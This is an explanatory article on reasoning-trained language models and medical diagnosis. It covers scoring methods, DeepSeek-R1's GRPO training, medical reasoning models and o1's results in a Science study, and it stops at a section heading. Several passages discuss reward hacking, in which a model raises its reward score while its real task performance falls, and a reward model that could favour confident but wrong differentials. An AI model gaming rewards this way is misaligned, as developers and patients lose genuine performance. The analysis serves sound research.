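# Reasoning-Optimised Language Models and Clinical Diagnosis

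## What reasoning models are and how diagnosis is tested

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 that April. All three did far better than their predecessors in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Diagnosis looks like a natural next use because it also seems to call for careful thought, and mistakes can have serious consequences. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to 31.8% of malpractice claims. Testing whether the gains carry over to diagnosis is harder than testing mathematics, partly because doctors sometimes remain unsure what a patient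 had even after treating them.

### From prompting to training

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its medical knowledge, and then train it further to follow instructions. GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) are general models, which tend to answer straight away unless a user asks them to show their working. This is a disadvantage on long problems, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token and so does little before an immediate answer.

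Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step in text, eased the problem without any new training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The prompt can include a few worked examples or just add "Let's think step by step". The model then writes intermediate steps, each of which feeds into the next, and does much better on complex tasks. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison called o1 a specialised extension of this trick, which he traced to a paper from May 2022.

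OpenAI trained o1 to reason using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. If a fixed rule or program can check whether the final answer is correct, the score is called a verifiable reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in training to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when one was failing. Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to reason on each question.

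A reasoning model produces text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Ma and colleagues define reasoning models partly by their "designed capacity for transparent inference", which overstates their transparency. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a model-written summary. Even a full trace may lack faithfulness, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 is the more useful of the early models for research, because DeepSeek published both the model and a detailed account of its training. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, the partly trained model that also underlies the general model DeepSeek-V3. They rewarded it for correct final answers without constraining the reasoning that led to them. Its reasoning traces grew longer during training, and the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American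 mathematics competition for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team added further training stages, some using ordinary writing and question-answering data, to produce R1.

OpenAI (2025) trained o3 with the same method, but used about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning and let the model reason for longer. The company also trained o3 to use tools such as web search while it reasoned, and to work with images in its chain of thought. The ability to work with images could matter for a doctor with a scan or a photograph of a rash.

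### Where things stand in late 2026

Much of the published medical research concerns o1, o3 or R1, all of which are now old. OpenAI has removed o3 from ChatGPT and plans to retire it for developers. The division between reasoning and general products has also faded. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and routed each request to either a quick answer or deeper reasoning.

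The strongest current models reason by default, and some don't let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, lists thinking as always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A request to disable it in Fable 5.2 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Users can still control the amount of thinking by choosing one of five effort levels, from low to max. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5.

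OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes much the same arrangement for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, neither of which has a setting for zero reasoning. OpenAI's sample code for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra sets the same effort parameter. Google lists low as the lowest level for both Gemini 4 Carbon, which defaults to medium, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which defaults to high.

Users have more choice about reasoning with smaller models, and can turn it off in Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. They can also turn it off in DeepSeek's V4 models, which reason at high effort by default. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains that these models return the chain of thought itself to the user.

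Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, states that GPT-5.1 performed no reasoning unless the developer asked for it, whereas earlier models defaulted to medium reasoning effort. A medical study that reports a score for GPT-5.1 without giving this setting may therefore have tested the model with its reasoning switched off.

### The stages of diagnosis

Diagnosis is a series of different tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the next. A hypothetical patient, a 61-year-old retired teacher, tells her doctor that for three weeks she has been tired, off her food and feverish in the evenings.

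The doctor starts by gathering findings. He asks about travel, medicines and recent treatment, and learns that a dentist pulled one of the patient's teeth five weeks ago, which she had not thought worth mentioning. He hears a heart murmur that nobody has recorded before. Blood tests show mild anaemia and signs of inflammation.

He uses these to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain his findings. He puts infective endocarditis first, an infection of the heart's lining or valves that bacteria from the mouth can cause. He ranks lymphoma, tuberculosis and giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of the arteries) below it. He then chooses tests to tell these conditions apart: several blood cultures, taken before she has any antibiotic, and an ultrasound scan of the heart. The cultures grow a streptococcus that commonly lives in the mouth, and the scan shows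 a clump of infected material on the mitral valve, so his final diagnosis is endocarditis. Management consists of weeks of intravenous antibiotics, and a surgeon's opinion if the valve begins to fail.

An early mistake here would be dangerous because doctors treat giant cell arteritis with steroids, which suppress the immune system. A doctor who never asked about the tooth or listened to the heart might well have prescribed them.

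### Test materials and scores

Researchers use several kinds of case, and each leaves the model a different share of that work. An exam question would describe the teacher in a paragraph, including the tooth and the murmur, and offer perhaps five diagnoses to choose from. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, lists medical examinations from the United States, mainland China, Taiwan and India as standard sources. Such questions are easy to mark by computer, but they are the least like clinical practice, since picking endocarditis out of five options is easier than thinking of it.

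A vignette is a patient case written for teaching or testing, usually with a free-text answer instead of a list of options. Its writer has still decided which findings matter. Clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) are published cases that have a confirmed diagnosis and are difficult even for specialists. The best-known series appears in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The cases are deliberately unusual, and because they are published, a model's training text may include the answers.

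Hospital records are the messiest material because they hold whatever staff typed at the time, with repetition, abbreviations and gaps. They might omit the teacher's tooth entirely. The diagnosis counted as correct is normally the one the hospital settled on, which can be wrong. In all of these materials, someone else has already questioned and examined the patient. The model has to ask the questions itself only in a simulated consultation.

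For a differential diagnosis, top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first condition on the list is correct. Top-10 accuracy is the share in which the correct condition is among the first ten. If a model's list for the teacher is giant cell arteritis, lymphoma, endocarditis, the case counts as correct for top-10 accuracy but not for top-1.

The Bond score grades how close the list comes to the correct diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 5. A list that includes the exact diagnosis scores 5, one with something very close scores 4, one whose closest entry is only related scores lower, and one with nothing close scores 0. The order of the list does not affect the score, so the model that put giant cell arteritis first would still score 5.

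Medical educators devised the R-IDEA scale to grade the reasoning documented in doctors' notes. It gives a score out of 10 that covers the case summary, the differential, and the explanations of the leading and alternative diagnoses. The scale suits language models because they readily write a paragraph on every alternative, while a busy doctor who has considered and dismissed lymphoma may not note it.

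Apart from multiple-choice marking, these scores rest on somebody's judgement. Is "bacterial infection of the bloodstream" very close to endocarditis, or only related to it? Researchers therefore often have two raters score the same answers and report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each mark. If two doctors each pass 80 of 100 lists and agree on 86, pₒ is 0.86. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. That is only moderate agreement, though 86% sounds excellent. On graded scales researchers often use a weighted version, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5. A high kappa shows only that the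 raters agree, and they may share the same mistake.

### Three questions that reports often merge

If a study found that o1 listed the right diagnosis more often than both GPT-4 and a group of doctors, the headline "Reasoning AI beats doctors" would treat three questions that need different evidence as one.

Testing whether a model is better than earlier ones requires only scoring them on the same cases in the same way. But a newer model usually differs from an older one in its size, training text and training cutoff date, as well as in its reasoning.

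Testing whether reasoning training improves diagnosis requires a matched comparison between two models, or two settings of one model, that differ mainly in reasoning training or reasoning length. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a good pair because they share a base model, although R1's later training stages make the comparison slightly less clear. Another option is to turn reasoning off in a current model. This measures only what writing out the reasoning adds on a given case, because any other changes from the training remain in both settings.

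Whether a model is better than doctors depends on which doctors, how long they had, what they could look up and whether the task resembled their job. A physician reading a typed case does only part of the usual work, because a colleague has already examined the patient and noted findings such as a heart murmur. The result also may not reflect reasoning training, since a general model might outscore the doctors in a study, and a reasoning model might improve greatly on its predecessor but still fall short of a specialist.

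### Why a gain in mathematics need not carry over

OpenAI's launch figures for o1 were already uneven. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 |
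| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 |

Of the three sciences, scores improved least in biology, the one nearest to medicine. That result is suggestive at best, because only 19 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions are biology and the gain was about one and a half questions. On MMLU, GPT-4o's scores were already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

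DeepSeek's figures show a similar pattern. It tested two intermediate versions of R1, one before and one after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

Reasoning models may not do equally well on competition problems and diagnosis. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, and valid steps lead to a certain answer. Diagnosis is mostly abductive, meaning that the doctor infers the most likely explanation from incomplete findings and can reason well but still be wrong. Even the steps that look deductive tend to rest on probabilities. For example, a plain CT scan can miss a brain aneurysm that has not bled, but *Critique of impure reason* presents it as a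 deduction that a patient whose CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling does not have an aneurysm.

A model's knowledge also limits what reasoning can achieve. If its training text had never linked dental work to heart valves, more thinking would not reliably supply the link. Google's *Gemini thinking*, written for the older Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, says that simple fact retrieval and classification do not require thinking, and recommends the most thinking for hard mathematics and coding. In diagnosis, recognising a classic presentation is close to fact retrieval, while working through a case in which two findings conflict is closer to a mathematical proof.

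The argument that reasoning training carries over to diagnosis rests on that second kind of case. Doctors often go wrong by settling on a diagnosis too early and then reading every new finding as support for it. A model that has learned to drop a failing approach to an equation might also drop a diagnosis of giant cell arteritis when the murmur does not fit. If reasoning training produces that habit in general, it should help most in cases where the first guess is attractive but wrong.

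## How reasoning training works and what it rewards

How a model learned to drop a failing approach partly determines whether it will also do so in diagnosis. OpenAI did not disclose o1's exact method, so DeepSeek's account of R1 is the best available guide to what this kind of training does. Very few of R1's training questions concerned medicine. Other researchers have since applied parts of the method to medical examinations, and their models scored between three and nine points higher than the models they started from.

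### From DeepSeek-V3 Base to R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3 Base has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues infer that this text included many worked solutions. The model could therefore produce plausible attempts at a problem before any reinforcement learning began. But when DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their scores on the AIME mathematics competition barely changed.

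This dependence on the starting model matters for medicine because reinforcement learning makes a model's better attempts more frequent but cannot reward a diagnosis the model never generates.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek put each question into a short template that told the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. Accuracy and format rewards counted equally. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. A rule compared a number or expression with the reference answer, and a compiler ran programs against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the tags were in place. A sound derivation and a lucky guess therefore earned the same accuracy reward if they ended in the same number. Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones.

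### How rewards change the model

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. The result of that comparison is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

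Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the only reward is for accuracy, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes the text of the four correct answers more likely and that of the other twelve less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

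The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

E is the average over questions and sampled answers, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model π_θ divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Multiplying this ratio by the advantage favours updates that make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip term removes any gain from moving the ratio further once it has passed a limit set by ε, which keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model too much. The last term penalises divergence from a reference copy of the model, π_ref. DeepSeek kept this penalty very small (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model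 could still change greatly over the course of training.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward a half-written answer will eventually earn. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, since the model may later contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

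R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning during training. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early stages, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not taught R1-Zero these habits from examples, although the base model's training data may well have included similar passages from the web.

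### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, partly to make the reasoning readable. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. DeepSeek collected several thousand examples, which it called cold-start data. It made most of them by taking R1-Zero's correct solutions and having human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a natural, conversational style.

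The rewriting put the reasoning into the first person. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to make the product more engaging for users, and they acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model too much. They add that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". So if R1 writes "Wait, I should think about that murmur again", its developers chose the "I" and the chatty tone.

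DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to write many solutions to each of a larger set of problems and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, then went back to V3 Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with scores from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer or whether an answer is safe.

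The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly at each point. SimpleQA is a test of obscure facts with short answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 30.3 |
| R1 after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 17.8 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 24.9 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 30.1 |

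On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1-Zero and the finished R1 scored about the same, at 30.3% and 30.1%. Both scored higher than V3 Base (20.1%) and the general model DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%), which suggests that reasoning training helps recall somewhat. Writing at length about a topic may bring up a related fact or expose a bad guess. But R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by only about 5 points on SimpleQA, compared with about 41 on the AIME, and it scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA (63.7% to 68.0%).

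### How much medicine R1 saw

Medicine was a very small part of the reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report that the reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 15,000 in logic and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. Most of the science questions were in chemistry and biology. Another 7.3% of them covered "other topics such as health and medicine", so at most about 1,600 questions were medical, or 2% of the reasoning questions. DeepSeek required questions to have checkable answers, and it left out even mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

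The same supplement compares R1 with V3 by subject on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. In health, R1 scored 78.7% and V3 74.2%. V3 had less room to improve in some subjects than in others, so it is fairer to compare how much R1 reduced the errors in each. R1 made 59% fewer errors than V3 in mathematics and 48% fewer in physics, but only 22% fewer in biology and 17% fewer in health.

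R1 made 26% fewer errors than V3 in law, a gain of almost 12 points, although the reasoning questions had no category for law. This suggests that the benefits extend beyond calculation. Guo and colleagues were surprised that subjects outside science improved, and suggest that long reasoning helps a model to understand the question. That could also help with a dense patient history. Later sections discuss direct comparisons of R1 and V3 on patient cases.

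### Why the habits might carry over

If R1 learned general habits of comparing, checking and going back, they should be useful in diagnosis too. These habits seem to correct errors that repeated guessing cannot, because separate attempts tend to repeat the same error, whereas a later step in one long trace can correct an earlier one. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Similarly, a general model asked 64 times about the retired teacher with a fever might answer giant cell arteritis again and again.

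R1 also learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. On 2024 competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Diagnosis requires a similar adjustment, since most patients have common conditions and a few need prolonged thought.

A further argument is that medical answers could also be rewarded in training. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could reliably mark answers without fixed rules if the answers were no longer than a sentence and it had reference answers to compare them with. A diagnosis such as "infective endocarditis" could be marked this way. On this view, R1's training included little medicine because DeepSeek concentrated on other subjects, not because diagnosis is unsuited to the method.

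### Why they might not

A model can be much better at reasoning than at recalling facts. In the figures that Guo and colleagues collected, OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, scored 63.6% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 7.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. GPT-4o had the opposite profile, scoring 9.3% and 38.2%, so a patient with a rare disease might well be better off with GPT-4o.

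Diagnosis also lacks dependable reference answers. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested R1 on three sets of patient cases. One set, drawn from emergency department records, has reference diagnoses such as "fever, unspecified fever cause", and R1's best score on it was 21.3%. R1 probably failed some of these cases because it named a specific disease where the record gave only a symptom.

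A faulty reference used in training can teach the model the error as well as lower its score. Suppose the hospital had wrongly recorded the teacher's illness as lymphoma, and 12 of a model's 16 attempts said endocarditis while 4 said lymphoma. GRPO would give each lymphoma answer an advantage of +1.73 and each endocarditis answer −0.58. The model would learn to repeat the hospital's mistake, and its average reward would rise as it did so.

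R1's training also gave it little practice at gathering missing information. Nearly all of its 800,000 fine-tuning examples consisted of one question and one answer, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may limit the model in longer conversations. The accuracy reward does not encourage a model to ask about recent dental work, or to say that it cannot decide until the blood cultures come back. DeepSeek did instruct the model that judged helpfulness to favour a request for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but the reward based on those judgements applied only to the last 400 steps of R1's training. Other developers have since trained models to seek evidence, as the section on simulated consultations describes.

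The hardest obstacle is that no rule can score the parts of diagnosis besides the final label, such as the order of a differential, the choice of the next test or the decision to wait a week. A developer could use a reward model to score these, but that risks reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained a model against their helpfulness reward model, as its reward kept rising while its success on programming problems fell. They therefore kept rewards from such models out of R1's reasoning training, and wrote that for complex tasks without a reliable reward model, "scaling up pure RL methods remains an open challenge".

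They also did not manage to reward individual steps of reasoning. It was hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one was right, and the reward model for steps was also open to hacking. All of these problems would be worse in medicine. A medical reward model that gave high scores to long, confident differentials might train a model to write them regardless of what was wrong with the patient.

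The claim that diagnosis cannot be marked at all seems weaker than the objections about knowledge and missing information, because a computer can check the final answer fairly well when a case has a confirmed diagnosis. Such checking is much less reliable for the judgements that lead to the diagnosis, which take up most of a doctor's time.

### Turning medical exams into checkable problems

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) aimed to create medical problems whose answers could be checked, as they can in mathematics. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections. They removed short questions, those that three small models all answered correctly, and those that might have more than one correct answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the rest without the options. This left 40,000 open questions, each with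 one reference answer.

Because diseases have many names, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to compare each answer with the reference and mark it true or false. They checked 200 of these verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was correct in 96.5% of those from the first stage of training and 94.5% of those from the second. A simple program that searched the text for the reference answer was correct in 70.5% and 74.5%, respectively.

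One of their own examples shows how sensitive the marking can be to wording. A 51-year-old man has worsening breathlessness and a weakened heart, and his ECG shows an irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves. The question asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a broad term for fast rhythms that begin above the heart's main pumping chambers. Most doctors would call the rhythm on that ECG atrial fibrillation, a more precise answer within that group. Whether that answer earns the reward depends on whether GPT-4o judges that it matches the reference.

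Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-4o attempted each of about 20,000 questions. If its answer was wrong, the researchers' program had it try again using a randomly chosen strategy: explore a new path, go back to an earlier step, verify the current answer, or criticise and correct it. When GPT-4o reached the correct answer, it rewrote the whole series of attempts as one continuous train of thought, with connecting words such as "hmm" and "wait", and the new model learned to imitate these rewritten versions. The second stage applied reinforcement learning with PPO to the remaining questions. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer received 0.1, and a response that gave no reasoning before its answer received 0.

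Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, used a less compute-intensive method without reinforcement learning. They collected 196,000 medical questions and kept the 37,000 that two versions of the general model Qwen2.5 both got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 then answered these with long reasoning traces, and the team kept the 23,000 traces that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on either all 23,000 or a varied selection of 1,000. They overstate their check when they describe each retained trace as a verified-correct reasoning process, because they verified only the final answer.

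The table gives average scores on medical and biological questions. Each project used a different mix, so only scores in the same row can be compared fairly.

| Model | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8 billion parameters | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 70 billion parameters | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| m1, 7 billion parameters, 23,000 examples | 51.3 | 60.3 | not used |
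| m1, 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 60.7 | 68.2 | not used |

HuatuoGPT-o1's gain shrank from 8.5 points to 3.1 when the starting model was larger. A plausible reason is that the larger model already had more of what training on GPT-4o's examples could add.

Long reasoning seems to account for only part of the smaller HuatuoGPT-o1's improvement. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the starting model scored 58.7% and the finished one 72.6%. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on the final responses alone, without the chain of thought, and then gave it the same reinforcement learning. This version wrote about 82 tokens per question and scored 66.4%. So 7.7 points of the 13.9-point gain came without a long chain of thought, presumably from the medical content of the examples and from practice at the questions, and the long chains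 accounted for the other 6.2 points.

m1's results point the same way about reinforcement learning. On the tests that Huang and colleagues chose, the 7-billion-parameter m1 scored 60.3, slightly ahead of the two small versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 at 57.5 and 59.4. Copying a strong model's traces was at least as good, at this size, as reinforcement learning on medical questions. DeepSeek found the same in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, and one that went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

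Other teams have gone back to multiple-choice questions as a source of rewards. Ma and colleagues describe two models, AlphaMed and BioMed-R1, whose developers rewarded little more than choosing the right option on selected difficult questions. They report that the models developed elaborate reasoning without any examples to copy. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit from multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't contradict the results for AlphaMed and BioMed-R1, because Chen and colleagues had trained their model to output the correct option directly, which left it no reasoning to improve.

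These scores all come from examinations, and the improvement may not carry over to work closer to diagnosis. You et al. tested five small models on their three sets of patient cases, using a procedure in which several copies of a model debate the diagnosis and alter findings in the case to see what changes. Three of the five, including m1, were built for medical reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reasoning model, had the highest average accuracy, at 40.2%. But it is newer than the model underlying m1, so its lead may come more from a better starting point than from any flaw in medical training.

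### When longer reasoning stops helping

Reinforcement learning helped HuatuoGPT-o1 more when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. It added 1.1 points to the version that wrote 82 tokens per question, 2.6 points to one that wrote 281, and 3.6 points to the full model, which averaged 712. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer chain gives the model more chances to find a line of reasoning that earns a reward.

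Those chains are short by R1's standards, and Huang and colleagues tested much longer ones. They limited how many tokens m1 could use for reasoning and measured accuracy as they raised the limit. Accuracy rose until the limit reached about 4,000 tokens and then tended to fall, which the team attributes to overthinking. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on the 2024 competition problems. These figures are consistent with the idea that medical exam questions need fewer reasoning steps than competition problems, but they don't prove it, because the two models are very different.

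The team also forced m1 to keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait" whenever the model produced it. This often leads a model to catch a mistake in mathematics, but in medicine it brought little overall benefit, and m1 sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues traced these failures to gaps and errors in the model's medical knowledge. Someone can recheck a calculation against the rules of arithmetic, but a model can recheck a diagnosis only against what it has learned about disease. Suppose a model diagnoses endocarditis in the retired teacher but has also learned, wrongly, that a new murmur at 61 is usually harmless. The longer it reconsiders, the more likely it is to apply that error and abandon the correct diagnosis.

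Adding knowledge through larger models and larger, better-chosen training sets kept raising accuracy after extra reasoning had stopped doing so, particularly on the hardest questions. The peak at 4,000 tokens therefore applies to models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, built on a base from 2024, and a model with more medical knowledge may be able to reason for longer before its accuracy falls. However, Guo and colleagues report that R1 still overthinks simple questions, even with 671 billion parameters.

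## The o1 study in Science: six experiments against earlier models and physicians

Multiple-choice examination scores are a poor guide to how well a model would diagnose a patient, whose possible illnesses have not been narrowed down to five. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on harder and more realistic cases, and compared it with earlier models and hundreds of clinicians. o1 was better than GPT-4 at diagnosing rare diseases and scored far higher on planning care, but it was not clearly better at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. Working from real emergency patients' records, it named the right diagnosis more often than two doctors did, mainly at the points where the records held the least information.

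### How the team set up the comparisons

Five of the six experiments tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, on written cases. Researchers had already given these cases to GPT-4 and to doctors, so the team mostly had to collect and score new answers from o1-preview. For the sixth experiment, the team gave the same hospital records to the finished o1, GPT-4o and two doctors.

The table gives the main results from four of the written-case experiments. "Attendings" are fully qualified hospital doctors and "residents" are doctors in specialist training.

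| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 CPCs | Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | 88.6% | 72.9% | not in this comparison |
| 20 teaching cases | Perfect R-IDEA scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| 5 management vignettes | Median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| 6 landmark vignettes | Median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

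The doctors' scores are historical controls, taken from earlier studies. The 34% on the management vignettes comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 doctors answered the cases between November 2023 and April 2024, half of them with GPT-4's help. The landmark scores come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a similar trial with 50 doctors. The doctors and o1-preview answered the same cases at different times, and different markers may have scored their answers, so differences in strictness could explain part of any gap.

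### Rare diseases in published cases

The first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, dated 2021 to 2024. o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Two physicians scored the lists and agreed on 84% of cases (κ = 0.66).

An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of these cases. o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 62 of the 70 and GPT-4 in 51, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.015). The two models performed equally well on 48 cases, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 on 5.

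One of the 17 was a patient with Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. GPT-4 suggested nine conditions, seven of which involved eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. It appears to have based its list on one finding. o1-preview put the correct disease first. Reasoning training might be expected to prevent errors like GPT-4's, although the team picked this case to illustrate o1-preview's successes.

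The Bond score can be generous because it ignores the order of the diagnoses listed. In another of the team's examples, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview ranked anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the correct infection third, but still scored 5 out of 5.

o1-preview also outscored doctors on 101 cases that an earlier study had given to them. According to *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that its author also submitted to *Science* as a letter, the model's top-1 accuracy on those cases was 66.3% and its top-10 accuracy 81.2%. The first figure is hard to square with the 52% for the full set. If the 101 cases all belong to the 143, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in only seven or eight of the other 42. The two figures may rest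 on different marking.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked o1-preview which test it would order next in 136 of the cases. Two physicians judged its plan exactly right in 87.5% of them, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. They agreed on 87% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.26 because most plans got the top mark, so the physicians would have agreed on roughly 82% of cases by chance.

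Generous marking is a bigger problem. For a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and the raters marked the plan as helpful. In one of its rare failures, it listed 20 tests for a patient whose diagnosis depended on her blood ammonia level, but left out the ammonia test. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, quotes Brodeur's own warning that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient.

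### Written reasoning and management plans

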